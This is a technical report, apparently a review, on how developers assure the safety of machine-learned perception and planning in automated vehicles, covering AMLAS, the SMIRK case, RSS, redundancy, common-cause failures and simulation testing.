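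Stage 4 covers training. The developers start from a network built for a self-driving truck, record the reasons for each decision, and choose among the candidate networks by weighing missed signs against false detections.

In stage 5, testers who did not help develop the chosen network try it on the verification set. They include many hard cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. For some networks, they can also prove mathematically that fog below a certain density will not change the label on any image in the set, but such proofs need too much computation for many networks used in industry. In an illustrative plot, the detector's score falls below 0.90 once the fog passes 0.5 on the paper's scale, so the engineers would have to argue that the car will not meet thicker fog.

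In Stage 6, engineers put the network into the car. The car's computer may need a compressed version that stores the parameters less precisely, so they repeat the verification on that hardware. They also plan how to monitor the network in use and what the car should do if the network stops meeting its requirements.

AMLAS assumes that someone has already correctly identified what the car needs from the component. Paterson and colleagues therefore say developers must combine it with methods that cover the wider system, and its result would form one part of a whole-vehicle safety case like those described in the UL 4600 standard. They also leave open how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds.

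### The SMIRK safety case

The SMIRK project applied AMLAS in full to a pedestrian emergency braking system and published the result. SMIRK is a driver-assistance function that exists only in a simulator, and its operational design domain is deliberately easy: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case needed 34 documents and other items of evidence.

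When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. Rules then reject physically impossible results, such as a pedestrian in the air, and the car brakes if the detection passes all the checks.

The hazard analysis is the reason for the second network, an anomaly check. The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that is not a pedestrian. They judged the first easier to control because the driver can still brake. That judgement would not apply to a robotaxi. Pavlitska and colleagues give the worst controllability rating to several hazards of perception networks in highly automated cars, because no driver could step in.

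An independent group tested SMIRK on images the developers had not used. The table gives the main results as shares of images, except in the last row.

| Requirement | Limit tested | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
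| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. Adding the anomaly check solved that problem but led to almost 18 times as many missed pedestrians at close range. The written requirement in the last row allows no more than 1% of sequences to have more than one miss. The complete system's rate was 2.3%, which would fail the requirement as written. The testers applied a limit of 3%, and the paper concludes that the system met every requirement.

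The anomaly check also added misses very unevenly across types of pedestrian. The verification set contained three of the simulator's human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. The paper's breakdown shows that 2,546 of the 2,762 added misses involved the road worker. All the added misses occurred within 50 metres. Each figure accounts for about a third of the images at that range, so the system missed the road worker in roughly 8% of his images, more than the 7% limit. The paper treats children as the most troublesome group and repeats the calculation only for them. The development data contained no road workers, which probably explains why the anomaly check rejected this one as unfamiliar. These rejections could have serious consequences because SMIRK continues to treat an object as an anomaly after rejecting it once.

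The team then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of parameter values appeared at least once. The car began to brake at the first possible frame in all 25, including four with the road worker. But this is weak evidence, because even if the scenarios were random samples, the failure rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence.

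Two of the 25 scenarios ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres from a car travelling at 11 metres a second. The detector worked correctly both times, but the car had too little room to stop.

The paper describes many of SMIRK's limits. The simulator shows only scripted objects, so the detector was exposed to very few kinds of non-pedestrian object. The anomaly check was unreliable within ten metres, and the team switched it off at that range. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The developers warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

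SMIRK shows that a team can carry out the whole procedure and that publishing the evidence lets outsiders find weaknesses in it. It does not show how safe the car would be. The team took the 93% figure from an AMLAS example and adapted other thresholds from earlier research, then checked in tests that these values were workable, but did not derive them from an acceptable number of collisions.

### From component figures to a figure for the car

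Vaicenavicius and colleagues supply that derivation for a simple case. A car drives at constant speed along a straight single-lane road on which stationary objects sometimes appear. Its perception system repeatedly estimates the distance to the nearest object, and the car brakes fully once an estimate falls below a threshold c. Stopping takes a shorter distance b, so between c and b the car has several chances to notice the object. It hits the object only if every estimate in that stretch is too long. The expected number of collisions is

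E[collisions] = P(hit) × E[objects]

where P(hit) is the probability of hitting an object that the car approaches. Engineers can study the two factors separately, the first by testing perception and the second by surveying roads.

Because errors in successive frames may share a cause, Vaicenavicius and colleagues use a limit that holds however the errors are related:

P(hit) ≤ min P(Dⱼ > c)

Here Dⱼ is the distance estimate in frame j, and the minimum is reached at the frame position where perception is most reliable. The car hits the object only if perception fails at every position, including that one, so the probability of a hit is at most the probability of failing there.

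Suppose the road has fewer than one object per 100 km, and perception fails for fewer than one object in 1,000 at the position where it is most reliable. The car then has fewer than 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ collisions per kilometre, or fewer than one per 100,000 km. If each of the two assumed limits holds with 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

Assuring components separately can require far less driving than road testing alone. For a stricter target of one collision per million kilometres, the paper combines a failure rate below one in 1,000 with fewer than one object per 1,000 km. If the true values are half these limits, 15,922 perception samples and a survey of about 26,500 km of road give at least an 80% chance of establishing each limit, at a combined confidence of 90%. With road testing alone, a developer would have to drive about 2.3 million km without a collision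 to reach the same confidence.

This method is conservative. If the car had ten chances to detect an object and the errors were independent, the probability of missing it all ten times would be (10⁻³)¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰, but the safety argument has to use 10⁻³. Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume independence only to prove that a system is unsafe, which they can do if even this optimistic estimate exceeds the target. The product of the two figures means little if engineers test perception on cardboard boxes and the road has mostly strips of tyre. The example also treats unnecessary braking as harmless, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic.

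*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) calculates the probability that a car obeys a driving rule. The car moves along a road divided into cells and must stop in a particular cell if a pedestrian is on the pavement just beyond it. At each step, a detector labels whatever is on the pavement as a pedestrian, another object or nothing. If the label is "pedestrian", the car follows a plan for stopping in the right cell. If it is "object", the car slows to one cell per step, and if it is "nothing", the car speeds up. The car's speed can change by only one unit per step.

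The method starts from the detector's confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each label to each kind of object:

C(i, j) = (objects of class j labelled i) / (all objects of class j)

Each label leads to a definite action, so the matrix also gives the probability that the car moves from one state, meaning a position and speed, to another:

Pr(s → s′) = Σ C(y, x)

Here x is the true class, and the sum covers every label y that makes the car go from state s to state s′. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence of states gives the probability of that sequence. Adding the probabilities of all the sequences that obey the rule gives the probability that the car obeys it.

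In one example, the detector labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as an object with probability 2/15 and as nothing with probability 3/15. A car that starts at ten cells per step needs all the available road to stop. During the first nine steps, "pedestrian" and "object" both slow it down, but at the last step only "pedestrian" brings it to rest. It therefore stops in the right place with probability

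(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089

The paper prints 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. A far better detector, which is right 98% of the time and makes each of the two errors 1% of the time, would reach 0.99⁹ × 0.98 ≈ 0.895, so the car would still fail to stop correctly in about one approach in ten.

These calculations treat every frame as independent, which makes the car look worse here. If the better detector kept the same label throughout each approach, the car would stop correctly 98% of the time. In the braking example, where one good frame is enough, assuming independence makes the car look much better. A developer therefore needs to know how the next component uses the frames to tell whether the assumption is cautious.

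Badithela and colleagues also varied the balance between missed pedestrians and false detections. A detector that missed fewer pedestrians made the car stop for them more reliably, but also stop more often when nobody was there, so no single setting was best for every rule. Their analysis covers only stationary surroundings and wrong labels. A sequel, *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2022), adds a matrix that records whether statements relevant to the planner, such as "there is a pedestrian", are true.

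### Do the shares add up?

These examples work because the car has one task and few ways to fail. On a real road, engineers may not think of every requirement. Uber's system, for example, did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A component can pass all its tests if nobody wrote the requirement it would fail. The search for unknown scenarios under ISO 21448 is meant to find these gaps, but engineers cannot know when they have found them all. Vaicenavicius and colleagues accept that for black-box systems, brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare for rare combinations of unfortunate conditions.

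Another way to reduce the problem is to write a partial specification, which lists some properties that any correct detector must have. Salay and Czarnecki devoted a later paper to this idea. Two simple examples of such properties are SMIRK's rule against flying pedestrians and the requirement that light fog should not change a label. Engineers can also use these properties to generate tests without new annotations. DeepTest, a method cited in the SMIRK paper, alters images in ways that should not affect the driving and checks whether a network's behaviour changes. These tests can reveal many errors, but a network that misses the same pedestrian in the original image and in every altered copy will pass.

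Test sets may also be too small to show that failures are as rare as safety requires. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian once every 1,000 miles whom it will kill unless perception works in time. To match the average of one pedestrian death per 465 million miles, perception could fail in only one of 465,000 such encounters. By the rule of three, developers would need about 1.4 million independent encounters without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. If perception may cause only a tenth of those deaths, because other components can also cause them, the number rises to 14 million. SMIRK's verification set has more than 200,000 images of pedestrians, but they come from 1,848 scripted encounters with three human figures.

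Developers can make better use of a limited test set by estimating failure rates separately for different conditions and weighting them by how often the car will meet each condition:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here pᵢ is the failure rate in condition i and wᵢ is the share of encounters that occur in it. The weights matter even more when a test set deliberately includes extra hard cases, as in AMLAS, because the raw failure rate on that set does not estimate the rate on the road. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night. If 10% of encounters happen at night, it misses 0.29% overall. If the operator extends its evening service and the share rises to 40%, the same detector misses 0.86%, almost three times as many. Dong and colleagues, whose work Paterson and colleagues review, use fault trees to bring failure probabilities for learned components into a safety case. A fault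 tree is a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident.

Even with weighting, engineers need data on each important condition. The levels AMLAS sets for the stop sign detector give 1,728 combinations of weather, light, obstruction and damage. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 for every combination would take about 5.2 million independent scenes without a failure. In practice, engineers have to assume that some combinations behave alike, and the evidence for that assumption is often weaker than the evidence for the test score.

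A change to one component can invalidate the share set for another, as with the tracker that stops masking a detector's misses. Suppose the stop sign detector has an independent 1% chance of reporting a false sign in each frame, and the car stops only after three reports in a row. At thirty frames a second, the car will stop for a non-existent sign about once every nine hours. If engineers make it respond after two reports so that it reacts sooner to real signs, it will do so every five or six minutes, and the detector's 1% limit will no longer be strict enough.

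Component contracts are meant to address this difficulty. A contract states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about its inputs and surroundings. According to Paterson and colleagues, Burton and colleagues proposed contracts for learned components so that developers could verify a system in modules. In the stop sign example, a decision component that acts on two reports would have to assume a false detection rate of about 0.1% to keep the original rate of false stops. The detector guarantees only 1%, so an engineer comparing the two contracts would find the mismatch before anyone drove the car. When a change does not affect any assumption, developers can keep the existing evidence.

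Contracts for learned components are weaker than those for conventional software because their guarantees are usually statistical. SMIRK met its limit on missed pedestrians only on average, so that limit would be a poor guarantee for a planner that has to protect road workers. The car must also detect when an assumption about its surroundings, such as the density of fog, no longer holds, which may require another learned component.

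Engineers can compare only the assumptions that somebody has written down. In the Cruise crash, the collision detection system depended on an accurate position for the person the car had just hit. A contract stating that assumption might have led an engineer to ask how well the lidar would detect someone lying against the bumper, but someone would first have had to notice the assumption.

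## The case for independent checks and redundancy

Engineers who assure components one at a time have to foresee every requirement and write down every assumption. Another approach is to assume that they will miss some, and that nobody can prove a large neural network safe, and to focus on limiting the harm a mistake can do. For example, engineers can require the car to keep enough room to stop behind the vehicle in front, even if they cannot specify what a pedestrian looks like. A small program can enforce that rule whatever path a network proposes. Redundancy limits the harm from mistakes in perception, because if one sensing system misses an object, another that works on a different principle will probably find it.

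### A simple checker for a complex component

Usually, a learned controller proposes a path and a checker tests it against a few rules. If the path passes, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car switches to a fallback, often a plan for reaching a minimal risk condition, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, explain why this appeals to people who have to assess safety. Let h be the rate at which the controller gets the car into dangerous situations, and let C be the checker's coverage, the share of those situations in which it prevents an accident. The accident rate is then

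h × (1 − C)

If the controller creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours and the checker handles 99% of them, the car has an accident once in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 300,000 hours without an accident. Establishing the two factors separately would take 3,000 hours without a dangerous situation and 300 staged emergencies without a failure, at a combined confidence of 90%. And if coverage stayed the same whenever developers retrained the controller, they could keep the evidence for the checker. (Terrosi and colleagues think this last hope is mistaken, and ran an experiment to test it.)

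A checker can make a learned planner safer in simulation. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a learned planner with a rule-based fallback layer, which rejects paths that leave the road, come too close to other vehicles or require impossible steering. The layer cut simulated collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%. It also made the car drive more timidly, increasing what the paper counts as passive behaviour by 29.5%.

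According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the logic that switches control to a fallback system adds complexity and new ways to fail, a risk that research on driving algorithms tends to neglect. The Cruise robotaxi's attempt to pull over after its collision is an example of this risk.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rules for a checker are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care as formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is meant to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident. The car could still be in one, since a car hemmed in on a motorway cannot stop others from swerving into it.

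The central formula gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at b_max while the rear car keeps accelerating at rate a throughout its response time before braking at b_min.

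Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ at half a second, a at 2 m/s², b_min at 5 m/s² and b_max at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it starts to brake and another 44.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres.

The guarantee follows by induction. A car that starts with a safe gap is in no danger until the gap shrinks to d. At that moment it still has room to stop, provided it reacts within ρ seconds and then brakes at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. The same argument then applies from the new safe gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a machine-checked proof for motion along the lane.

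The proof holds only if its assumptions do. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs 34 metres, and with only 29 it could hit the front car at about 25 km/h. Engineers could cover this case by raising b_max, but as b_max increases, the required gap approaches 54 metres, the distance needed if the vehicle ahead were already stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because the choice determines how much care counts as reasonable. RSS also allows a car passing a parked van to assume that nobody hidden behind it will run out unreasonably fast, so the car can obey every rule and still hit a child who does.

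A checker with few options may also have to brake hard. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares an RSS checker with a design that can switch between several complete driving channels. The RSS checker had to brake at 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop, and could not keep the car in service in the tests where an object stayed in front of it.

### Independent channels and the data they save

RSS deals with planning and takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. For perception, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundancy. Their target is one fatal error in 10⁹ hours, a thousandth of the rate they estimate for human drivers. Testing for that rate directly would take billions of hours of driving.

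They propose instead to build three sensing subsystems on different technologies and let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. At least two must then fail together to cause a mistake. Suppose each misses a danger with probability at most p in any hour, and that for every pair

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(one fails) × P(the other fails)

where c is 1 if the failures are independent. There are three pairs, so the probability of missing a danger is at most 3cp². False alarms can cause accidents too, because a car that brakes hard for nothing may get hit from behind. Counting them in the same way brings the total to 6cp².

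If c is 1, p must be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for the total to be 10⁻⁹. By the rule of three, testers could show this with about 230,000 failure-free hours for each subsystem, whereas testing the combined system directly would take 3 billion failure-free hours. They could also use recordings if they assume that the car's own driving has little effect on what its sensors detect.

BMW applied similar reasoning to its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, explain the method with a simplified example. A camera, a lidar and a radar each face the same 1,000 encounters with pedestrians. The camera misses none, the lidar one and the radar two. Allowing for the small sample, their estimated failure probabilities are roughly 0.1%, 0.2% and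 0.3%. If the car brakes whenever at least two of the three detect a pedestrian, and the failures are independent, the probability that it fails to brake is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A test of the combined system would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate, a hundred times as many.

Mobileye builds its self-driving system around this idea. One channel uses only cameras, and the other uses only radar and lidar. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* explains that each channel has to sense everything and build a full model of the surroundings. Many other systems combine the sensors' data into a single model, so an error in combining the data can affect the whole result. TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports that Mobileye plans to use its multi-sensor system in a robotaxi service of its own.

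Redundant systems need a way to settle disagreements. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025) summarises Mobileye's approach. If the car brakes whenever any one of three sensors signals it to, needless braking becomes three times as likely. A majority vote avoids that, but it works only for yes-or-no questions, and three systems may propose three different paths. Mobileye therefore uses a primary system, a guardian and a fallback. The guardian checks whether the primary system's plan is valid, and the car follows the fallback's plan if it isn't. At least two of the three must fail for the car to follow a bad plan, because a bad primary plan takes effect only if the guardian wrongly approves it, and a bad fallback plan takes effect only if the primary system or the guardian has also gone wrong.

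### Checks on learned planners and learned perception

Waymo objects to pure end-to-end systems partly because people cannot follow how they reach decisions, and it has added a validation layer to its own learned driver. The layer checks every path the driver proposes and blocks any that exceeds physical limits, breaks traffic law or risks a collision. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes the layer as a separate AI-based system that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. This departs from the original idea of a checker simple enough to verify thoroughly. A learned checker may judge complicated traffic better than a few formulas can, but it brings back some of the assurance problems that a simple checker was meant to avoid. Waymo gives no figures for how often the layer intervenes or how many collisions it prevents.

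In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) report results for a rule-based guard attached to TFv6, an end-to-end network that turns camera, lidar and radar data into a path and a speed. The guard's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Each rule sets a limit on acceleration or steering, and the obstacle rule uses a stopping distance based on RSS. If a command breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the closest command that doesn't.

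Researchers tested the same network in simulation, with and without the guard, on 100 short routes that presented rare hazards with unfamiliar objects and layouts.

| Share of runs | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed successfully | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Collision with fixed surroundings | 15.0% | 7.7% |
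| Penalised for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard made the car safer but slower. On matched routes with familiar objects, where the network already did well, the success rate fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.3%. Pedestrian collisions fell from about 19 to 9 in 300 runs, with each route run three times, so the collision figures are based on few events.

A check can also act earlier, on the output of perception. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, studied a simulated car that follows another along a lane, using neural networks to estimate its distance from the car ahead and its position in the lane. They collected about 5,000 pairs of true values and the networks' estimates in varied weather, then used them to train another network to predict the range of true situations that could have produced a given estimate. While the car drives,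 the correction gives the controller the most dangerous situation in that range. If fog makes a car 15 metres away look 25 metres away, and the range is 14 to 27 metres, the controller acts on 14.

The tests covered 54 scenarios, one for each combination of three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real perception networks, it crashed or left its lane in 45, including every scenario with fog or rain. The correction made 33 of these safe (73%), and those trips took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

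In the other 12, the true situation sometimes lay outside the range the correction network predicted. Miao and colleagues prove that their method keeps the car safe if the range always includes the true situation, but in tests on new data it did so only 91.2% of the time. The results also depended heavily on the controller. With the same perception networks and correction, one controller stayed safe in all 15 of its corrected bad-weather scenarios and another in only 6.

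### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) considers two sensing systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or once in 100 million hours. The paper calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but its own figure of one injury accident per 50,000 hours of human driving implies a factor of 2,000.

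Now suppose that a fraction β of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both. The probability that both fail in a given hour becomes

βp + (1 − β)²p²

with p at 10⁻⁴. The table shows how quickly the shared part takes over.

| Failures with a shared cause | Both fail, per hour | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 million hours |
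| 1% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |

If one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, the pair fails a hundred times as often as it would if all failures were independent. Treating each hour as one trial understates this difference. When failures last only a second, independent failures coincide far less often than the table shows, while shared failures are just as frequent.

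Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence through the factor c, which is about 100 in the 1% case. But c can change as the subsystems improve. If developers make each system ten times as reliable and 1% of the remaining failures still have a shared cause, joint failures become only ten times rarer instead of a hundred, and c rises to 1,000.

Showing by testing that shared causes are rare also takes a lot of driving. By the rule of three, showing that they account for less than 1% of failures takes 300 failures of one system during which the other kept working. At one failure in 10,000 hours, that means 3 million hours of driving. For shared causes to add no more joint failures than chance does, their share of failures, β, has to be below 10⁻⁴. Showing this takes 30,000 failures and 300 million hours, as long as a direct test of the pair. Nearly all of the reduction in testing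 therefore comes from assuming independence, which developers have to defend with engineering arguments.

BMW's example has the same weakness. If two sensors both fail for a shared reason in one of every 10,000 pedestrian encounters, the true failure probability is about ten times the calculated 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such case. Werling and colleagues assume independence for a first analysis, and their full framework includes a separate step for dependent performance.

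Developers respond by making the channels as different as they can. Werling and colleagues train the camera, lidar and radar networks on separate datasets, so that a gap or labelling error in one dataset does not affect the others. This helps less if the datasets share a gap. Data collected by two fleets in the same cities may lack any example of a pickup being towed at an odd angle, and two teams with the same labelling instructions may both leave out people in wheelchairs. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) goes further and describes two completely separate self-driving systems. But both systems still encounter the same scenes, so a rare one, such as an overturned lorry, is unusual for both.

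*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires the complete system to fail no more often than human drivers do and to be free of unreasonable risk, with the company stating openly where it draws that line. Mobileye's safety argument therefore does not rest entirely on multiplied failure rates. Mobileye (2026) reports that the certification body TÜV SÜD formally recommended the company's safety management system in March 2026. That assessment concerns how the company manages safety, so it does not establish how often the two channels fail together.

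### Bad weather and Tesla's visibility detector

Weather can make redundancy less effective even when each system fails for its own reasons. Suppose it is foggy for 1% of driving hours, and each of two sensing systems fails independently in one foggy hour in a hundred and never in clear weather. Each system then fails in one hour in 10,000 overall. Both fail together in one foggy hour in 10,000, or one hour in a million overall. Multiplying the two overall failure rates would give one hour in 100 million, which is a hundred times too low.

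Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that bad weather causes different mistakes in different sensors. In fog, a camera may miss an object while a lidar detects objects that are not there, and a miss by one and a false alarm from the other are not a joint miss. They also argue that a degraded sensor will signal that it cannot support high speeds, so the car will slow down and any remaining mistake will do less damage. This second argument requires the car to recognise that its sensors are degraded.

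Tesla's experience suggests that it can be hard to make a checker independent of the system it checks. Its driver-assistance product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses only cameras to see the road. When Tesla began to remove radar in 2021, it added software to check for degraded camera views and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that the investigators reviewed, the software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Perception and its checker failed on the same occasions, presumably because both depended on the same degraded images.

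Tesla began work on an improved detector in June 2024. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, but would not have affected the other six. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the updated detector or which cars had it. Tesla has also announced a new way of reading its camera sensors, which it says eliminates the degradation from glare.

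The nine crashes are not enough to estimate the detector's coverage, because there is no crash to report when it gives a timely warning. Failures may also have been under-reported because of limits in how Tesla labelled its data. NHTSA moved its investigation of about 2.4 million cars to a more detailed stage in March 2026. The evidence applies less directly to cars with several kinds of sensor, because glare that blinds a camera does not affect radar.

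### Checkers that depend on what they check

An RSS checker uses distances and speeds supplied by perception. In the earlier example, if perception overestimates the front car's speed by 10%, the calculated safe gap falls from 29 metres to 24, and the checker accepts a gap five metres too short. If perception misses the car, the checker has no gap to calculate. An RSS checker could not have accounted for the woman under the Cruise robotaxi unless another part of the system had detected her.

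Such a checker does protect against errors in later stages. RSS uses the present positions and speeds of other vehicles, with fixed assumptions about how they might move, so a learned model's wrong forecast does not disable it. When Waymo's cars mispredicted the path of a towed pickup, a rule about the gap to the object ahead would probably have made them brake sooner, if perception had located the pickup correctly.

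The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built is less independent of the system it supervises, because it takes its objects, map of the scene and planned path from the same network whose commands it corrects. To reduce this dependence, it also reads radar returns directly and treats any solid object on the planned path as an obstacle. In one test, the network mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated towards it, but the guard stopped the car because the radar detected a solid object. The researchers acknowledge that the guard's corrections are safe only if perception reports the hazard.

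Waymo's validation layer may have a similar dependence. Waymo says that the decoder that generates the car's possible paths also produces signals for validating them, and that the driving model's structured outputs, such as its list of objects, allow checks while the car is driving. A person missing from that list could therefore be missing from both the plan and the check. Waymo calls the layer independent but does not explain whether it processes the sensor data itself.

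The same concern applies to testing. Waymo starts from one foundation model, a large network trained for many purposes, and adapts it into a Driver, a Simulator that creates test situations and a Critic that evaluates the driving. Waymo then uses each of these large models to train a smaller one that is efficient enough to run in cars or over huge numbers of simulated miles. Because all three share the foundation model, they can all benefit from improvements in how it represents the road, but they can also inherit its flaws. If it represents towed vehicles badly, for example, the Driver may mishandle them, the Simulator may rarely produce a realistic one, and the Critic may fail to flag the Driver's mistakes.

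Waymo responds that the Critic exists to keep the Driver from "grading its own homework." The company also combines several evaluation methods with expert judgement and collects feedback from riders and local people. This feedback is the strongest part of Waymo's answer, because a collision or complaint comes to light whether or not the foundation model interpreted the scene correctly. However, it arrives only after the car has made the mistake on the road. A separate role does not by itself make the Critic's errors independent of the Driver's, and Waymo has not published how often the two are wrong about the same thing.

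### How training can weaken a checker

A checker can become less effective as the controller improves, even if the two share no sensors, data or software. Terrosi and colleagues explain that training teaches the controller to avoid many of the dangerous situations that the checker used to handle. The situations that remain are rarer, but a larger share of them may be too difficult for the checker as well, in which case its coverage falls even though the checker itself hasn't changed.

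The researchers tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural network set the car's steering and speed from camera images, while a checker with no learned parts used lidar to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. They saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the checker. They then replayed each run, letting the checker brake during the last two seconds before a crash, to see whether it would have prevented the crash.

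The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had the most training, in default traffic and with twice as many vehicles. Crash rates are per kilometre.

| | Version 2, default | Version 5, default | Version 2, more vehicles | Version 5, more vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes without checker | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Checker's coverage | 76% | 57% | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes with checker | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.173 | 0.204 |

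Without the checker, the fifth version was clearly safer than the second, crashing 26% less often with more vehicles on the road. With the checker, however, it crashed 18% more often, because the checker prevented a smaller share of the crashes. A developer who measured the checker's coverage on the second version and assumed that it still applied to the fifth would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

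Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their car crashed every few kilometres even with the checker, and all five versions came from a single course of training. In the replays, the checker could prevent crashes but not cause them, as it might on a road by braking hard in front of another car. The checker made every version safer, so the results give no reason to leave it out, but they undermine the claim that developers can measure a checker's coverage once and keep using the figure.

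This matters most for developers who retrain often. It may matter even more if they use the checker's alerts in training, a possibility Terrosi and colleagues raise for future work, because the controller would then learn to avoid exactly the mistakes the checker catches. They conclude that developers need to assess the controller and checker together after every change to the learned part. Dangerous situations are too rare in real traffic for developers to do this on the road each time, so most of the testing would have to happen in simulation.

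## The case for testing the whole system in simulation

Terrosi and colleagues could measure how a checker's coverage fell with training because their car crashed only in a simulator. Those who favour making simulation the main evidence argue that safety is a property of the whole car in traffic, so developers should test it there with every component running. The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco came from combinations of behaviour that tests of single components were unlikely to produce. In a simulator, developers can try millions of such combinations without hurting anyone. They can put a child behind every parked van and repeat the same scenes the day after they retrain a network. According to Waymo, by February 2026 its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and its software had driven billions of miles in simulation.

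### Scenarios and coverage

Scenario-based testing concentrates on chosen situations because most miles are uneventful, and a simulator that only reproduced ordinary driving would waste most of its computing time. A scenario describes a short stretch of traffic, including the road, the road users and what each of them does. Engineers take scenarios from crash reports and recorded drives, or design them by hand. They usually start with a description in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses while the car turns right", then pick the quantities that can vary and give each one a range. Choosing a value for every quantity produces one test.

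Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran this example with Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving system. The pedestrian set off 7 to 15 seconds after the car did, walked 4 to 7 metres, hesitated for 1 to 3 seconds and walked on. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres. The researchers drew 1,294 combinations of these values at random, and 2% were unsafe. Most of the unsafe runs formed one cluster, but others lay far from it, and a few hand-picked tests would not have revealed the pattern.

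Recorded traffic gives more natural scenarios. For *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 800 clips from over 100 hours of roadside video at 15 Beijing intersections, and rebuilt the intersections and traffic in the CARLA simulator. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does, so if it brakes where the original driver did not, the car behind may drive into it. Yu and colleagues accepted this limitation because they judged existing models of reactive traffic unstable at crowded intersections.

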